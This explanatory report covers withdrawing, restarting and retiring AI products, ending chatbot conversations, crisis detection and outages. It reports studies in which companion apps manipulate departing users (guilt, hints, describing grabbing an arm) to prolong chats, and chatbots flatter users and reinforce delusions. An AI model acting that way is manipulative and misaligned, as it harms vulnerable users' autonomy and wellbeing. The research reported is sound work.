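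Both orders made the return depend on proof that the risk had gone, without setting a date or requiring investigators to finish their work first. "Finding the cause" should therefore mean understanding the fault well enough to show that the fix removes it. If the label reader misreads "mcg" (micrograms) as "mg" (milligrams), engineers can block doses in those units without knowing which training photos caused the mistake.

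The numbers from the medicine app show why the fix needs a test. Keeping the label reader off is worthwhile as long as the chance of a remaining fault is above 2 percent. Suppose the engineers are 90 percent confident in their fix. That leaves a 10 percent chance that the fault remains, so the feature should stay off. They then run a test that would catch a remaining fault 95 percent of the time, and it finds nothing. The chance that the fault is still there falls to

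*(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90) ≈ 0.6 percent*

and the feature can return. The result depends on the 95 percent, so the test has to include the kinds of photo that caused the original mistakes.

Bringing the feature back for 1 percent of users limits the damage if the engineers are wrong. A fault that would harm 25 people a day across the whole app would harm one person every four days. But the fault would also be harder to notice, and a two-day trial would have about a 61 percent chance of passing without an injury even if nothing had been fixed. The company should compare the app's readings with the printed labels during the trial instead of waiting for someone to get hurt. GPT-4o's trial before launch failed for a related reason, since OpenAI measured whether users liked the model and not whether it flattered them.

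Fable's return met most of these conditions. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. However, the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming.

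The models returned in stages. On June 26, the government allowed a select group to use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The group comprised more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted its controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1, 19 days after the withdrawal. Starting with government-approved organizations made sense for a security risk, but it meant that the public waited longer for the model with stronger safeguards than those organizations waited for the one with fewer.

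It was clear who had to agree to Fable's return, but not what they required. Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, which is too vague to test. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards. That may reduce the chance of another sudden stop, but it has little to do with whether this fault was fixed.

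Perez proposes that an emergency order should state its reasons and the conditions for resuming, and name who can certify that those conditions are met. The order would expire after a short period unless the authority showed again that it was necessary. A company's own safety stop should instead stay in force until someone ends it, because a timer might switch the label reader back on while the engineers were still looking for the fault.

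The person at the company who decides whether to restart a feature should not have built the fix or have a bonus that depends on how many people use the feature. The company should choose that person, and a deputy, before launch. It should also record the evidence behind the decision to restart, so that if the fault returns, such as wrong medication doses, investigators can start by looking for what the first investigation missed.

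## Ending a conversation with a chatbot

Withdrawing a chatbot ends every user's conversation at once, but far more often a single conversation ends while the product keeps running. The user may leave, or the product may close the chat or transfer the user to a person or a crisis service. A badly designed product can make it hard for a user to leave, or it can close the chat when the user needs help.

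### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Anyone can close an app without the model's cooperation, but some people say goodbye first, as they would to a friend, which gives the product a chance to reply before they leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports that users said goodbye in between 12 and 23 percent of conversations in three sets of chatbot data, and more often in longer conversations.

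The researchers tested how six popular companion apps, which offer AI characters as friends or partners, respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a character and then said goodbye. The researchers classified the 1,200 replies by hand. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4 percent of replies used emotional manipulation to keep the user from leaving, ranging from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing, produced no such replies.

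Users create the characters on some of these apps, so the audit does not prove that the companies planned the replies. But the result for Flourish suggests that a company can prevent such replies.

To test whether the replies work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Each person then got either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read the same manipulative replies, or a plainer neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

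| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Further messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
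| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer. People stayed out of curiosity or wrote back in anger, not because they enjoyed it. In a sample of 250 people who kept writing, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

The hint worked best, yet it made people no more likely to want to quit the app than a neutral farewell did, so we cannot rely on the risk of losing customers to discourage companies from using it. The study shows that a product can delay someone who has already decided to stop, although an extra 82 seconds is a small harm in itself. De Freitas and colleagues did not follow people for weeks, so the study does not show that these replies make anyone dependent.

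A chatbot should normally treat a goodbye as a stop command, answer it briefly and ask nothing further. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 system prompt* (2026) tells the model not to ask a departing user to stay or "try to elicit another turn". Chatbots should make an exception for a user who has just written about suicide, because "I'm going now" may mean that the user plans to attempt it. A reply that asks whether the user is safe and gives a crisis number prolongs the conversation for the user's benefit rather than the company's.

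Leaving should also stop the product from sending messages to bring the user back. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on the companion platform Character.AI, describes emails from new characters meant to draw users into more chats. A user who has said goodbye should be able to turn off such messages from the same screen.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human interaction. Companion services would have to offer a convenient way to leave and stop promptly when a user asked to do so by button or keyword. A person would have to take over the conversation if a user explicitly spoke of carrying out suicide or self-harm. Five government bodies adopted the final measures on April 10, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China and four co-issuing authorities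 adopted Interim Measures*. The measures took effect on July 15.

The final measures also require a safety assessment before a service launches and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. An assessor could repeat the goodbye test on each app and publish the share of replies in which the chatbot tries to keep the user from leaving.

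### Should a chatbot end a harmful conversation?

Supporters of letting a chatbot end a chat argue that some conversations deepen delusion, dependence or thoughts of self-harm. They say the chatbot should stop such a conversation because continuing it makes the problem worse.

There is good evidence that some conversations with chatbots involve delusions. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. About half of the logs included pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half included discussions of whether the AI was sentient. More than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages flattered the user or affirmed their ideas. One user died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

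Most of these chats were with GPT-4o, but *DelusionEval* (2026) found that newer models still showed the behaviors associated with delusional spirals when given conversation histories from 18 people who had reported them.

Neither study shows how common this is, because both looked at people who had already reported harm. According to The Star (2025), OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15 percent expressed explicit suicidal intent. Many of them would presumably have had the same symptoms without a chatbot.

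The second claim, that continuing makes the problem worse, has weaker support. In the logs Moore and colleagues studied, conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. After a user expressed such interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. This looks like a feedback loop, but someone already absorbed in a chatbot will probably both write such messages and stay longer. The harm also seems to come more from what the chatbot says than from how long the chat lasts, so a chatbot that gently questioned a delusion could do some good by continuing.

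Even if both claims are true, the conclusion follows only if closing the chat would leave the user better off than anything else the chatbot could do. But the user can open a new chat or another app within seconds. One of the 19 users had a chatbot write a message to preserve its personality, then pasted it into new conversations.

A long chat may still be worth ending for a technical reason. A model reads the earlier conversation and tends to stay consistent with it, so it may keep flattering a user because it has done so for hours. In December 2025, Anthropic reported testing its models by having them continue conversations from older Claude models. They corrected course in only 10 to 37 percent of the sycophancy conversations, though the company had not selected these for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction. In conversations involving mental health struggles, suicide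 or self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91 percent of the time and Sonnet 4.5 73 percent.

A product could close a conversation that has gone wrong and immediately offer a new one, with a short explanation. The new chat should keep any warning signs from the old one, such as a mention of suicide, but not the character or the flattering replies.

### The danger of cutting someone off

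A person who writes to a chatbot about suicide at three in the morning may have nobody else to talk to. If the chat closes, they lose that contact and any further encouragement to seek help, and may feel rejected. In its published protocol for such conversations, Anthropic similarly says it wants Claude to remain supportive because crisis intervention depends on reducing isolation and making people feel heard.

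That reasoning comes from the way people help one another. No trial seems to have compared users whom a chatbot cut off with users it kept talking to, so the size of the danger is unknown. The possible harm is severe enough that companies should avoid abrupt cut-offs even without such a trial.

An interruption can also fail to protect the user. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes a test in which a simulated user discussed a suicide plan with a companion character. A content filter interrupted after 18 turns, but the conversation resumed on the next turn and the planning continued. The app never provided a crisis resource.

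A chatbot can change how it behaves without ending the chat. It can leave a role-play, stop expressing affection, state that it is software, and question a false belief without mocking the person. It can suggest sleep or a break to someone who has been chatting all night. If the user may be in danger, it can keep talking while it directs them to human help.

Whether a chatbot should end a conversation depends on the danger. A user who insults the chatbot for an hour loses little when the chat ends. If a user believes they have discovered a new law of physics, the chatbot needs to stop agreeing, and a fresh conversation may help. The decision is harder when a user describes a plan to hurt somebody else, because the chatbot must refuse to help with the plan but can no longer try to calm the person down if it closes the chat.

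### What Claude may end

In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its models the ability to end conversations in its consumer apps. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) explains that the company did this mainly for the possible welfare of the models, though it is highly uncertain about their moral status. In tests, Claude Opus 4 had tended to end simulated conversations with users who persisted in harmful requests or abuse.

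Anthropic's model may end a chat when a user explicitly asks, or as a last resort after several attempts to redirect the conversation. Anthropic tells it not to do so when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The user can start a new chat at once, or edit an earlier message to continue the old one from that point. Ending a chat is therefore a very mild sanction and would do little to keep a determined user away from a harmful subject.

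Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 system prompts* (2026), from June, told the model to give an abusive user a single warning before ending the chat. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, noticed that the September version for Fable 5.1 left this out. When he asked the model, it replied that it could still end chats, under instructions that Anthropic does not include in the published prompt. It said it would first try several times to redirect the conversation and then give a clear warning. If a user asked to end the chat, it said it would first confirm that the user understood this was permanent.

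The model's account of its own instructions fits the policy from 2025, but it does not prove what those instructions say. Users should not have to question a chatbot to learn when it may end their conversation, so Anthropic should publish this part of the instructions too.

The September prompt also dropped a passage telling Claude never to encourage users to keep talking to it, but kept the rule about respecting a goodbye. The deletion is a reason to test whether Claude now encourages dependence, but isn't proof that it does, because the prompt is only one influence on the model.

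### What ChatGPT does in distress and in long sessions

OpenAI mostly tries to change the response rather than end the chat. In September 2025 it was starting to send conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which it said applied safety rules more consistently. It also planned to let users name trusted contacts, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). It added break reminders for long sessions.

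OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that ChatGPT gave 65 to 80 percent fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards after OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that compliance in tests rose from 27 to 92 percent on prompts involving psychosis, and from 77 to 91 percent on those involving suicide.

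These are large improvements, but OpenAI set the standard and ran the tests. A score of 91 percent also means that nine in every 100 test cases about suicide received an unsatisfactory response. The tests assessed ChatGPT's replies, and better replies do not necessarily mean that more people slept, called a friend or survived.

OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can break down in long conversations, and was working to carry a warning from one chat to the next. In 2026 it described safety summaries, part of an effort to recognize risk that becomes clear only over time. This work covers self-harm and harm to others, but not yet cases where a user's belief in a private discovery grows over several weeks.

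Break reminders are easy to add, and they may help someone who has lost track of time. But a person who believes a sentient machine has chosen them can dismiss a reminder with a tap. OpenAI could measure how much reminders help by showing them to a random half of users in long sessions and comparing how soon each group stops and how many return the same night.

### Detecting a crisis

A chatbot can bring in help only after the model, or a separate classifier that scans the conversation, detects that the user needs it. Claude's app uses both. When its classifier detects a possible risk of suicide or self-harm, the app shows a banner with helplines for the user's country. The classifier also responds to fiction on these subjects.

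A user can die if a chatbot fails to detect that they are suicidal. OpenAI has found that its classifier sometimes failed to block content because it rated the content as less serious than it was. This is more likely when people use indirect language, such as the many euphemisms for suicide.

A false alarm is less serious than a missed case, but false alarms are far more common because most messages are harmless. OpenAI estimated that 0.05 percent of messages, or 500 in a million, contain explicit signs of suicidal intent. If a classifier caught 90 percent of these and wrongly flagged 1 percent of all other messages, then in a million messages it would catch 450 real cases, miss 50 and raise 9,995 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 23 would be real.

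Whether that many false alarms are acceptable depends on what an alarm does. A banner that someone can dismiss does almost no harm. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* says it is better to show the banner too often than too rarely, although once shown, it does not reappear for about two hours, even if the person's condition gets worse. Sending police to the homes of 22 people who are not in danger for each one who is would be much harder to defend. Some of those visited by mistake would only have been writing fiction, and others might never again tell anyone how they felt.

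A stricter classifier raises fewer false alarms. Moore and colleagues had a language model score messages from 0 to 10 and counted a message as suicidal only at 9 or above. Human reviewers confirmed 69 of the 81 it flagged. The study did not establish how many suicidal messages the model missed by scoring them below 9.

A company can use the sensitive setting to trigger the banner and the strict one to alert a trained person. Without the strict setting, human takeover would need a large staff. At two minutes per alarm, the 10,445 alarms in the example would take about 350 hours of work for every million messages. People in crisis would have to wait in a long queue, much as Waymo's cars did during the blackout.

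### Referral, refusal and human takeover

Most chatbots hand users over to a person only by giving them a phone number to call. Anthropic does not send conversations to helplines, so the person who answers knows nothing about the chat. This protects privacy, which may make people more willing to write honestly, but someone who has just spent an hour explaining their situation has to start again with a stranger.

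Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) note in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* that only a minority of people who see a crisis line in search results contact it. They tested what 17 chatbots do when a user declines outside help. In 2,550 scripted conversations, a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, refused outside help up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

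All the chatbots recommended outside help, and in 99.7 percent of cases they did so in their first reply. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending it after the user refused once, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten refusals. In each of the five model lines the researchers could compare, the newer version stopped sooner than the older one.

How persistently a chatbot asks about safety is a poor measure of care on its own. Once the subject had changed, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in 0.7 percent of its replies. The Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply after a refusal, but rarely mentioned outside help again. The sooner a chatbot stopped referring users to outside help, the more likely it was to present itself as their support. This may comfort someone briefly but leave them more alone afterward.

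The chatbots rarely tried to find out why the user had refused help. Of 8,818 replies urging outside help, 2 percent asked what stood in the way. A user may fear the cost, the police or a parent finding out, and each fear calls for a different answer. Suicide prevention trainers teach people to ask, but no one has tested whether this works when a chatbot asks.

Common Sense Media (2026) judged Claude more favorably in March. Its testers found that the app offered crisis resources and held firm when users pushed back. The two results are compatible because Nepal and colleagues tested later models directly, without the instructions, banners and other safeguards that a company adds to its app. Someone using the bare model through another company's product may get less protection.

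### What California and New York require

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have and publish a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

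New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm and to refer the user to a crisis service. Operators must also remind users of any age that they are not talking to a person, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that.

Neither law requires a human to take over the chat. Nepal and colleagues point out that current laws also don't specify what a chatbot should do after the user refuses a referral. All 17 chatbots in their audit would pass a test that required only a first referral, including those that dropped the subject one message later. Regulators could ask companies to report what happens after a refusal and how many people who see a helpline number use it. A company can count taps on the number without listening to the call.

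### Character.AI's limits for minors

Character.AI went further than either state required. In October 2025, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by November 25. Until then, it would limit them to two hours a day and gradually lower that limit, according to Nolan (2025) in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the change affected about 10 percent of the company's 20 million users.

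The company said that regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". This concern is a stronger reason to restrict open-ended chat than bad content is. If the danger lies in teenagers' attachment to the chatbot, a better filter will not remove it. Minors could still use Stories, a more structured feature.

A limit for minors works only if the company knows which users are minors. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warned that Character.AI asked for a date of birth but did not verify it, so a child could enter a false one. The company had promised new age checks, but *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* reports anecdotal evidence that young people still got in.

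No published study appears to have measured whether the teenagers who lost access slept better, felt lonelier, or moved to another app with fewer safeguards. The available evidence consists of personal accounts. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, some users supported stronger protection for minors but described abrupt restrictions as the loss of something that helped them cope. They wanted alternatives and time to adjust.

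Character.AI gave teenagers less than four weeks before ending their chats. The company could reasonably act quickly, because a longer period would have prolonged their exposure to any harm the chats were doing. It could still have offered each teenager a list of people and services to turn to before the last chat closed, and surveyed volunteers a month later to learn what had replaced the conversations.

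## Retiring a product or model that people depend on

Retirement is the planned, permanent withdrawal of a whole product or model, or of the servers and support it needs. Character.AI made a narrower change when it closed open-ended chat to teenagers, which ended one part of its product for some of its users. An emergency stop prevents harm a product is about to cause, as when an operator switches off a label reader that gives wrong doses. A product due for retirement usually still works, so most of the harm comes from people losing it, and the operator normally has time to reduce that harm.

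An emergency stop becomes a retirement if the product never returns, and a company that runs out of money may retire a product as abruptly as it would stop a dangerous one.

### What users lose

| Loss | Example | Measures that help | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | An assistant that reads letters aloud to a blind user | Notice, and a period in which old and new run together | The replacement may do the job less well |
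| Data | Three years of conversations | Export, then deletion | Few other products can use the exported file |
| A paid-for device | A robot that needs its maker's servers | Offline operation or a refund | A bankrupt maker may have no money for either |
| A relationship | A companion the user talks to every night | Notice, a chance to say goodbye, or transfer to a new operator | A different model may feel like a stranger |

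Advance notice makes the other measures possible, because nobody can export their chats after the account has closed. Running the old product alongside its replacement for a while lets users find out what the new one cannot do before they lose the old one. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, some organizations can turn on certain older models for a limited period while they adapt their work.

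Most companies do much less. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan et al., 2026) examined 30 cases since 2023 in which a company withdrew, restricted or altered an AI companion. Users had no adequate notice in 20 of them, and no practical help, such as an export tool or a refund, in 22. One exception was Inflection, which let users of its chatbot Pi export their conversations when it shifted its focus to business customers. An export preserves the conversations, but users who want to continue them have to use a different model.

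### The two removals of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. It reversed this within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the model back, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). Some users grieved for the old model, and others complained about the quality of the new one. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a comparison of Japanese and English comments, quotes one user who had "cried all morning" and another who found that the new model contradicted itself.

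On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers wanted more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It also said that newer models now had more personality and more tone settings, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Developers could keep using it through the API, which lets other software send requests to a model.

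The 0.1 percent figure makes the group look smaller than it was. Even at ChatGPT's spring 2025 size, 0.1 percent of weekly users was half a million people. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) points out, so most users could not have chosen it. If one user in 20 pays, 0.1 percent of all users is 2 percent of those who had the choice. Neither percentage measures how much these people relied on the model.

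OpenAI had named GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 as the models that users' feedback had improved. It then retired GPT-5.1 on March 11, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Anyone who switched to GPT-5.1 on GPT-4o's last day had to switch again 26 days later. An operator that recommends a replacement should expect to keep it available for much longer than that.

Some users did not want a replacement. Three days before the retirement, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that people were making their own versions of the model. The API was still open, so a user with some technical skill could reach the original model without ChatGPT's app. The most attached users may therefore lose safeguards such as break reminders.

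### The robot that needed its maker's servers

Embodied's Moxie was a 15-inch robot with an animated face, made for children aged five to ten. Its buyers included parents of autistic children. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* explains that Moxie held conversations by connecting to a language model in the cloud. It therefore could not do its main job without the company.

In December 2024, Embodied told customers that it was closing and that their robots would probably stop working within days, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024). A funding round had fallen through. The robot cost $799, and Embodied offered refunds only to people who had bought one in the previous 30 days, Latin Times reported.

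Later that month, Embodied announced a plan for OpenMoxie, a program that runs on the owner's computer and replaces the company's servers (AppleInsider's *Moxie robot may be saved by a last minute open sourcing effort*). Embodied also kept its servers running longer than the first notice had suggested, and now planned to end its cloud operations by January 30, 2025 (Robots-Blog's *OpenMoxie Release*).

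To use OpenMoxie, owners had to install a final update on the robot and follow a setup guide. Embodied told them in *OpenMoxie Release* that it had no customer support left and referred questions to a Reddit group. *I don't Want You to Die* (2025), a study of who US adults hold responsible for the loss of such a robot, notes that OpenMoxie requires significant programming skills. It may have kept the robot working for a software engineer's child, but few other parents could have set it up without help.

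Embodied deserves some credit, because a company that is closing has little reason to spend its last weeks on former customers. But that is a bad time to start writing offline software. A maker could build a basic offline mode before it sells the first robot, and set aside money to run the servers for a while if it fails. If the servers cost $3 a month for each robot, a six-month reserve would add $18 to the price. The company would have to keep the money where its creditors cannot claim it.

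### Who gets the chats when a company is sold

Character.AI's product is set to outlast the company that built it. The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, under a procedure that lets it keep operating while it sells its assets (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026)). On December 2, it announced that a company called Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of more than $32 million. Disney is to pay $20 million for other assets, including a license to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. The bankruptcy court must still approve both deals and has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8.

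According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), accounts, characters and chat histories will move to the new owner, so users can carry on without interruption. For someone attached to a character, this is much better than a shutdown, but it also gives a company they don't know everything they told the character.

A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected to the sale before the auction. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the data covers more than 21 million US accounts and includes conversations about suicide and eating disorders, some of them with characters that posed as therapists. Under the terms initially proposed, the buyer could have resold the data and would not have had to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honor deletion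 requests. In that policy, the company had told users that it did not sell personal information for money. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the opening contract also depended on a court order to move the chats without users' further consent.

Character.AI replies that Smirks and Pangs is buying a platform to run, not data to resell, and that the buyer is committed to high standards of privacy. Users can rely on this commitment only if the court makes it a binding condition of the sale. *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that Oregon's attorney general obtained a court-appointed monitor to review what happens to the chats. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) calls for a further step, pausing the sale of the data and models until the court knows how the company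 built the models.

More than 2.1 million of the accounts are registered to minors. Character.AI now says the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. This meets one of the coalition's main demands, but the exclusion will miss children who gave a false date of birth. It also doesn't seem to cover chats that users wrote at 16 if they have since turned 18. Teenagers may want a copy of their conversations before the company deletes them, but it has not announced whether they will get one.

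A fairer transfer would let each adult choose to move their chats, download them or have them deleted before the sale closes. Creditors would probably receive less, because the platform is worth more with its users' histories. Many people would never respond when asked to choose. For them, the safer default is deletion after several months of reminders, since someone who has stopped using a companion loses little when its chats disappear, but a leak could still hurt them.

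### What research has found about losing a companion

Replika, a companion app, removed erotic role-play in February 2023 without advance notice. The characters remained, but many users felt that theirs had become someone else. In a survey for *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about. They expected to mourn only a pet more. These were predictions, and people often misjudge how they will react to a loss. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a comparison of Reddit posts that found stronger signs of loss after Replika's change than after the switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

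The companion app Soulmate shut down completely with about a week's notice. Do and colleagues describe an earlier study of 58 of its users, most of whom experienced the shutdown as a real loss. Users often called it a death and tried to recreate their companion on another app.

Do and colleagues also ran the largest study. For 19 of their 30 cases, they collected about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it. They used software to classify each one for signs of distress, and used three unrelated forums to allow for wider trends. When a change took effect, the odds that a post expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5 percent on average, and the odds for anxiety rose by 10.1 percent. If 2 percent of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before a change, about 2.2 percent would afterward.

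The estimate for suicidal thoughts is uncertain enough that the true change could be zero. The software also classifies posts by their words and short phrases, so it may wrongly count "they killed her" as a sign that the writer is in danger. The researchers included most of the milder changes only if users had complained about them, which probably makes the average effect look larger than it is.

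Their comparison between cases is more useful to a company planning a retirement. Loneliness rose more at the start where users had no practical help, with odds 49 percent higher than where they had some. Notice made no clear difference at first, but signs of depression grew more in the following days where notice was lacking. The study counted Soulmate's single week as adequate notice, however, so it provides little evidence about the effect of several months' notice. Do and colleagues also cite an experiment by other researchers in which people who were warned before an AI interaction ended felt less loss than people who were cut off, especially if they were strongly attached.

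Who ends the relationship may also affect how users cope. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026), which drew on 307,717 posts from five Reddit communities, found that users who had decided to leave showed more closure than those whose companion the company had taken away. This may be partly because people leave when they are ready. Users who thought a change was reversible kept trying to fix it and had trouble moving on. OpenAI's quick reversal in August 2025 helped people who had lost GPT-4o overnight, but it also gave them a reason to believe that another protest would bring the model back.

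### Does a company owe its users a gradual ending?

People on one side of this dispute argue that a company may end a service it no longer wants to run. Every old model needs computers and staff, and OpenAI argued that retiring some lets it improve the ones most people use. If the model also has known faults, each extra month exposes users to them. Users' strong attachment can also be a warning sign. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's concern that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to fight its retirement.

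The other side holds that a company that designed a product to be warm and available at all hours, and charged for it, helped create the dependence and should bear some of the burden of ending it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues accept that some of these relationships need to end, but find that an ending becomes traumatic when the company cuts the connection without support. Do and colleagues suggest that companies offer temporary access to the old model where they can.

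GPT-4o is a hard case. Most of the chats in Moore and colleagues' study of delusions were with it, but other users regarded it as a friend, and some may have been right that it helped them.

GPT-4o's known faults are a weaker reason for retiring it than they first appear. It was ChatGPT's default model until August 2025, so it would feature in many harmful conversations even if it were no worse than its rivals. Newer models also reinforce delusions, so retiring GPT-4o prevents less harm than it seems to. OpenAI did not give delusions as a reason for the retirement. It had sold access to the model for six months after restoring it and left it available to developers, which is hard to reconcile with a view that it was too dangerous to keep.

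The argument from dependence also has a gap. It supports retiring a model gradually when its users are attached to it but otherwise well. If a user believes that GPT-4o has revealed a secret law of physics, three more months of the model agreeing with them could do serious damage. Yet the same user may be the most distressed by a sudden removal, particularly if they believe the model is alive.

How much notice to give before retiring a model depends on how quickly the benefit of further notice shrinks. Suppose a faulty model seriously harms ten users a month who would be fine on its replacement, and removing it without warning would put 40 others into crisis. If a month's notice reduces the 40 to 20, the total number of people harmed falls from 40 to 30. If a second month prevents only five more crises, the total rises to 35, because the model harms another ten people in the meantime. A fault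 that harmed 30 people a month would justify removing the model at once.

Nobody has these numbers for GPT-4o. On the available evidence, a company in OpenAI's position should close the old model to new users, set a retirement date a month or two away and keep to it. It should offer a data export and let people try the replacement alongside the old model. It should move users who show signs of delusion to a safer model sooner, explain why and offer human help, although it will fail to detect some of them and will move some other users by mistake. It could also remove the old model from randomly chosen groups of the remaining users a week or two apart and compare how the groups fared, which would help it set a better date for the next retirement.

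## Availability, false stops and user expectations

Consumer AI products sometimes become unavailable for minutes or hours. Some of these interruptions are faults, and others are false stops, in which a protective system halts a product that was working properly. Users often cannot tell which has happened, and if interruptions are frequent, they may switch the protection off.

### How downtime adds up along a chain

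Availability is the share of time during which a service works. A service with 99.9 percent availability is down for about 8.8 hours a year.

Most AI products need several services at once. Suppose an assistant that reads out the day's appointments depends on the home internet connection, a login service, the model and an online calendar, each available 99.9 percent of the time. If they fail independently, all four work together for

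*0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 99.6 percent*

of the time, so the assistant is down for about 35 hours a year. Each of the four companies can truthfully advertise 99.9 percent.

Shared causes of failure make a fallback less useful, but they slightly reduce a chain's downtime. If the four services were always down at the same time, the assistant would be down for only 8.8 hours.

One weak service can account for most of the downtime. Anthropic (2026) reported that its consumer site, claude.ai, was available 99.36 percent of the time in the 90 days to August 26. At that rate, it would be down for 56 hours a year. If the assistant's model service had the same availability, the assistant would be down for 82 hours a year, or 56 if the other three services never failed.

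OpenAI (2026) reported 99.91 percent availability for ChatGPT between December 2025 and March 2026. The two companies' figures cover different months and may count partial failures differently, so they do not show which service is more reliable. OpenAI also warns that its figures are averages across subscription tiers, models and error types, and that availability may vary for individual customers.

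The percentage also doesn't show how long each interruption lasts. One 8.8-hour outage in a year and 526 one-minute interruptions both give 99.9 percent. Someone chatting about recipes would probably prefer the short interruptions, but those interruptions could repeatedly disconnect an agent during a booking.

### Who lost what in the outages of 2026

On July 23, 2026, routine maintenance at one of OpenAI's network suppliers spread to more equipment than intended and cut off traffic to one region. The disruption began at 7:44 a.m. Pacific time, and engineers started moving traffic to other regions about an hour later. OpenAI (2026) reports that some users of ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and its service for developers got errors or slow replies. The disruption also affected file searches, file downloads and image checks for harmful content.

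Services had begun to recover by 11:16, but then the supplier's automatic protection against denial-of-service attacks (floods of traffic meant to make a service fail) activated in more regions. It dropped traffic that OpenAI needed, which caused a second wave of errors, and full recovery took until 2:26 p.m. OpenAI's account mentions no attack, so the second wave appears to have been a false stop.

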